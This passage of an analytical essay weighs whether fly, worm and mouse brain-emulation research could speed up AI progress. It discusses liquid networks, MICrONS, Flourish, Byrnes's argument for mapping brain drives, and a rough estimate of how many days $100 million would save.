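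The best argument that the liquid equation has helped AI well beyond one company involves Mamba, a state-space design that several companies have since built into language models. The same report places Liquid-S4 in the line of research that led to Mamba, because Liquid-S4 let the input change how a state-space model updates its summary. The argument depends on that step having been important. But Mamba's designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, connected their use of the input to the gates of older recurrent networks, which engineers could have borrowed without the liquid neuron.

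The sceptics have the better case about the current models, because other groups reached similar designs without drawing on liquid networks. There is no reason to doubt that liquid networks shaped how the developers think about design, since they know best what inspired them, but that inspiration is weak evidence of spillover.

Liquid networks are linked more directly to brain emulation by people who worked on both. Hasani and Radu Grosu, two of the liquid neuron's inventors, also co-wrote the 2018 paper on OpenWorm's c302 software. Hasani then co-founded Liquid AI. Emulation research had therefore helped to train someone who now builds commercial language models, a kind of spillover that the five questions can easily miss. In this case, he and his colleagues seem to have taken from worm modelling a standard way to describe neurons and a preference for small networks, rather than a discovery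 about how the worm's brain works.

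## What small-animal results say about emulating larger brains

The fly and worm models have given AI very little so far. Some people find this reassuring, while others think it only shows that nobody has yet emulated the parts of a brain worth copying. These results can't settle that disagreement, but they support some steps of the argument about larger brains much better than others.

### Why partial emulations might be dangerous

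*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations of the human brain will come before complete ones, that some will contain useful algorithms, and that AI developers will copy those algorithms, leaving less time to make powerful AI safe.

According to the essay, a finished emulation would be welcome because it would be a person with human values who might protect everyone else from dangerous AI. But solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would give developers useful parts without producing the person, and the essay predicts that most projects will end up in that range.

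The fly and worm work fits the claim that partial emulations come first. Researchers have modelled feeding, motion vision and crawling separately, but nobody has yet put together a whole animal. The work also suggests that AI developers would copy a useful algorithm if they had one, since engineers have already adapted the fly's smell circuit for search, image recognition and language models, often for small gains. Google helped to map the male fly's nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*), so at least one leading developer doesn't have to wait for other people's data.

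The claim that partial emulations will contain algorithms worth copying has much less support. Shiu and colleagues' model is probably a good partial emulation of how a fly starts to feed, but it contains nothing that AI clearly lacked.

The essay also predicts that using machine learning to fill gaps in modellers' knowledge of the brain will make a model more capable without making it much more like the brain, because training rewards whatever works. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly vision networks only partly support this. Some did the task well even though their motion cells preferred the wrong direction, but an ordinary network with as many trained parameters did it better.

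### Has anyone emulated enough to tell?

The essay attributes the lack of spillover so far to slow progress in neuroscience. That is plausible, but it could also excuse any negative result. The essay counts something as a partial emulation if it captures part of what makes human brains powerful, so when a model yields nothing useful, anyone can say it captured the wrong part.

To make the reply testable, its supporters would need to say in advance which model would be good enough. For the fly, a model that learns would be a sensible choice. Suppose researchers build one that learns new smells and correctly predicts the results of learning experiments not used to build it. AI researchers then study it for several years and find that its learning rules do no better than existing ones, even in much larger networks. This would count against the reply, because emulation would have succeeded at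 something AI developers care about without giving them anything they could use. No model is close to this yet, including Asis's model, which uses a learning rule taken from earlier experiments.

A mouse would be a better test than a fly of whether enlarging an emulated brain makes it more capable. One commenter on the essay suggested emulating flies, then mice, then small primates, arguing that an emulated mouse would never turn into a runaway superintelligence. The author replied that someone else could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it. Fly research does little to support this worry. Adding columns to the fly vision model would give it a wider or sharper view, but probably no new abilities. The cortex may be different, because similar-looking tissue handles sight, hearing and planning, so enlarging it might add abilities.

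The US intelligence community has already funded a search for algorithms in mouse cortex. The MICrONS programme grew out of the question of whether AI could improve by learning how the brain learns, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Its researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex. *MICrONS* (2022), from IARPA, which ran the programme, reports that they also delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that handled noise better, and that in 2019 a brain-informed algorithm outperformed the state of the art for the first time in the programme.

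A former manager of MICrONS adds, in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, that the program's researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million. Research on a larger brain may therefore have helped AI somewhat more than the whole-brain fly models have. But coping better with noise is a modest gain, and the money raised doesn't show whether the companies sold anything based on a brain algorithm.

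### The case for mapping brains anyway

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in 2023 that connectomics would probably make AI safer. He agrees that a project to emulate a whole human would do harm along the way, but defends brain mapping in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, which AI developers would very much like to have. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as hunger and compassion, which give the learning algorithms goals.

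Byrnes thinks a complete map would help much more with the drives than with the learning. The cortex is fairly uniform, and tens of thousands of papers have already described it, so he expects a full map to add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully study about ten more each year. At that rate, studying 3,000 groups would take 300 years, whereas a complete map would cover them all at once.

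An AI system's reward function, which scores how well the system is doing, plays a similar role to these drives. Byrnes thinks developers can build powerful AI without knowing how humans come to care about each other, but may need to know this to make the AI care about people. Marblestone and Payne make a similar argument in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, and point out that existing partial brain maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

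The fly evidence fits Byrnes's view quite well. Simulating the FlyWire map helped Christie and colleagues find out how the taste of sugar reaches the dopamine neurons that signal reward, which is the kind of circuit Byrnes wants to understand. But the map didn't show how dopamine then changes synapses.

The worm evidence is less encouraging because neuropeptides, which the hypothalamus relies on heavily, caused some of the clearest mismatches between wiring and activity in worms. A map of the human hypothalamus would therefore be much more useful if it also showed which cells make each peptide and which can detect it.

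The essay partly accepts the case for connectomics. It says that a project that only mapped connections wouldn't produce an emulation and may or may not help AI, but that publishing a mouse connectome would probably make it easier for someone else to build a partial emulation. It also expresses doubt that research which avoids the question of how intelligence works can reveal much about what a very intelligent system would end up wanting.

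### Why a frozen brain may not show how it learns

Byrnes's confidence about the cortex depends on a connectome recording the brain's connections at a single moment. It shows the connections that learning has produced, but different learning rules can produce the same connections.

Suppose a map shows that an animal has two synapses, one for each of two smells, and both have a strength of 0.3. Under one learning rule, each synapse's strength equals how often a reward followed its smell. Under another, the animal adjusts both synapses until their combined strength equals how often a reward came. The first rule gives these strengths if the smells always came separately and a reward followed each 30% of the time. The second gives the same strengths if the smells always came together and a reward followed 60% of the time. The map doesn't include the animal's history, so it can't show which rule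 the animal used.

A simulation built from the map has the same problem if its synapses never change. Neurons respond to input within milliseconds, but long-term changes in synaptic strength take minutes to hours, and synapses grow and disappear over days or weeks. A model without these changes might behave plausibly for a minute and then go wrong.

The essay accepts that a frozen emulation wouldn't be very dangerous, because a human who could function for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which AI developers already have. Its main concern, like Byrnes's, is therefore models that reveal how the brain learns.

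Freezing the synapses doesn't make a project safe forever, because researchers could map several animals with different experiences and look for what changed. Schons puts the cost of a map at about $100 per neuron for small animals, or around $14 million for a fly brain and $30,000 for a worm. Comparing ten trained flies with ten untrained ones would then cost about $280 million, and the same experiment with worms about $600,000. Mapping only the fly's memory centre would be much cheaper. These comparisons could rule out some learning rules, though they wouldn't reveal the correct one by themselves.

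Full emulation also requires learning, so any protection a frozen model offers will disappear as researchers get closer to that goal.

### How much would $100 million speed up AI?

A 2026 post on LessWrong tries to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on brain emulation research. That is about what Schons thinks it could now cost to map a whole mouse brain. The calculation is in an appendix that Anthropic's AI model Claude mostly wrote, and which the post describes as rough. It multiplies two shares:

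3% × 7% × 365 days = 0.8 days.

The 3% is neuroscience's share of AI progress. The appendix lists 20 major ideas in deep learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced two (neural networks themselves and convolutional networks), weakly influenced five, and had no meaningful influence on the other 13. It suggests a share of 20% on a generous reading of the whole history of AI, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. The post gives 3% as an average over the possibilities, with zero as the most likely value.

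The 7% is $100 million as a share of one year's spending on relevant neuroscience, which implies annual spending of about $1.4 billion. The post gives figures ranging from $0.5 billion to $4 billion, depending on what counts as relevant. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, or $0.8 billion a year.

The appendix labels the result as an acceleration "per year of AI timeline", which seems to be a mistake. If powerful AI is ten years away rather than one, $100 million is a tenth as large a share of research spending, but there is ten times as much AI progress for it to speed up. These effects cancel, as the appendix states, so a single payment of $100 million saves 0.8 days in total. Saving 0.8 days per year would take $100 million every year.

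| Assumption | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | $100 million as a share of a year's research | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| Low estimate | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| High estimate | 10% | 10% | 4 days |
| Share from the whole history of AI | 20% | 7% | 5 days |
| $0.8 billion a year on relevant research | 3% | 12.5% | 1.4 days |
| $4 billion a year on relevant research | 3% | 2.5% | 0.3 days |
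| Emulation helps AI ten times as much per dollar | 3% | 7% | 8 days |

Combining the 20% share, the $0.8 billion total and the tenfold advantage gives about three months.

I added the tenfold advantage, and the number is arbitrary. The original calculation assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. This assumption surely conflicts with the essay, which argues that ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, while emulation research has to produce them to succeed.

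An average of 0.8 days also obscures the rare breakthrough that people worry about. A 1 in 2,400 chance of speeding up AI by five years would give about the same average. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100 would expect $100 million to speed up AI by an average of 18 days.

The fly and worm results can't show which of these chances is closer to the truth. Even if 30 independent projects had all failed to produce a breakthrough, we could only rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance above about 10% per project. Ruling out a 1% chance would take about 300 failures, and the projects would need to resemble the larger ones that people are worried about.

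### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

The essay cites the startup Flourish as evidence that AI developers would use brain algorithms if they could get them. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, relays a WIRED report that the company raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money from Bezos. Five weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported from its own sources that Flourish was in talks to raise money at that valuation, and that Lux Capital and Google Ventures had agreed to be major investors.

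Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025 to build AI that uses less than a tenth as much power as current systems. According to Deutscher, they plan a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, which are groups of neurons thought to be important for processing information. The company hopes for a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to offer a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists as wanting to gather data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

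This makes it more believable that developers would copy a useful algorithm, since some are ready to pay for the search. It doesn't show that the brain has a single core algorithm, or that electron microscopes would reveal it. Investors often fund projects that will probably fail, and Flourish could make money from efficient AI even if the efficiency came from ordinary engineering. The LessWrong estimate implies that $500 million of typical neuroscience would speed up AI by only about four days, so Flourish's investors must either expect much better results or care more about lower power bills than faster progress.

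Flourish would probably make good use of any cheaper way to study brains, so emulation researchers who develop one could speed up the company's work. But if Flourish finds the important algorithms first, an emulation project will have less to reveal. The essay's author accepts this but doesn't think one company's search makes it fine for others to add to the danger.

### Does spillover matter if AI is advancing anyway?

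AI has advanced a great deal using artificial neurons that barely resemble real ones. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the early theory behind them "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argued that spillover from emulation research to AI hardly matters, because AI companies are already improving their systems quickly without it.

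The sooner AI would reach a dangerous level without any help from brains, the less spillover from emulation research could speed up its arrival. Suppose AI would reach that level in eight years, but five years from now an insight from emulation research doubles the speed of progress. The remaining three years become 18 months, so AI reaches the dangerous level 18 months sooner. If it would have taken six years without the insight, AI gets there only six months earlier, and if it would have taken four, the insight comes too late to make a difference. Each month lost could be more harmful when fewer are left for safety research, but an insight that comes too late does no harm of this kind.

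The essay's author gave two replies. The first is that governments might pause AI development, and spillover would then matter more because a new algorithm that needs little computing power would make the pause harder to maintain. The second is aimed at people who want emulations to make AI safer. Their plan works only if a human brain can still do something important that AI can't, and in that case a partial emulation might give that ability to AI developers first. Both replies seem right, though the second doesn't apply to someone who wants emulations for medicine. Schons originally hoped emulation would make AI safer, but is now less certain because AI is developing so fast.

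Faster AI also makes it cheaper to map larger brains. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome could take up to 17 years, and that human proofreading alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the map could take about five years and $100 million, partly because of AI software that traces neurons. Researchers may therefore be able to test the essay's argument on a mammal much sooner than they expected, but they will still need experiments on living mice to learn how the connections change.
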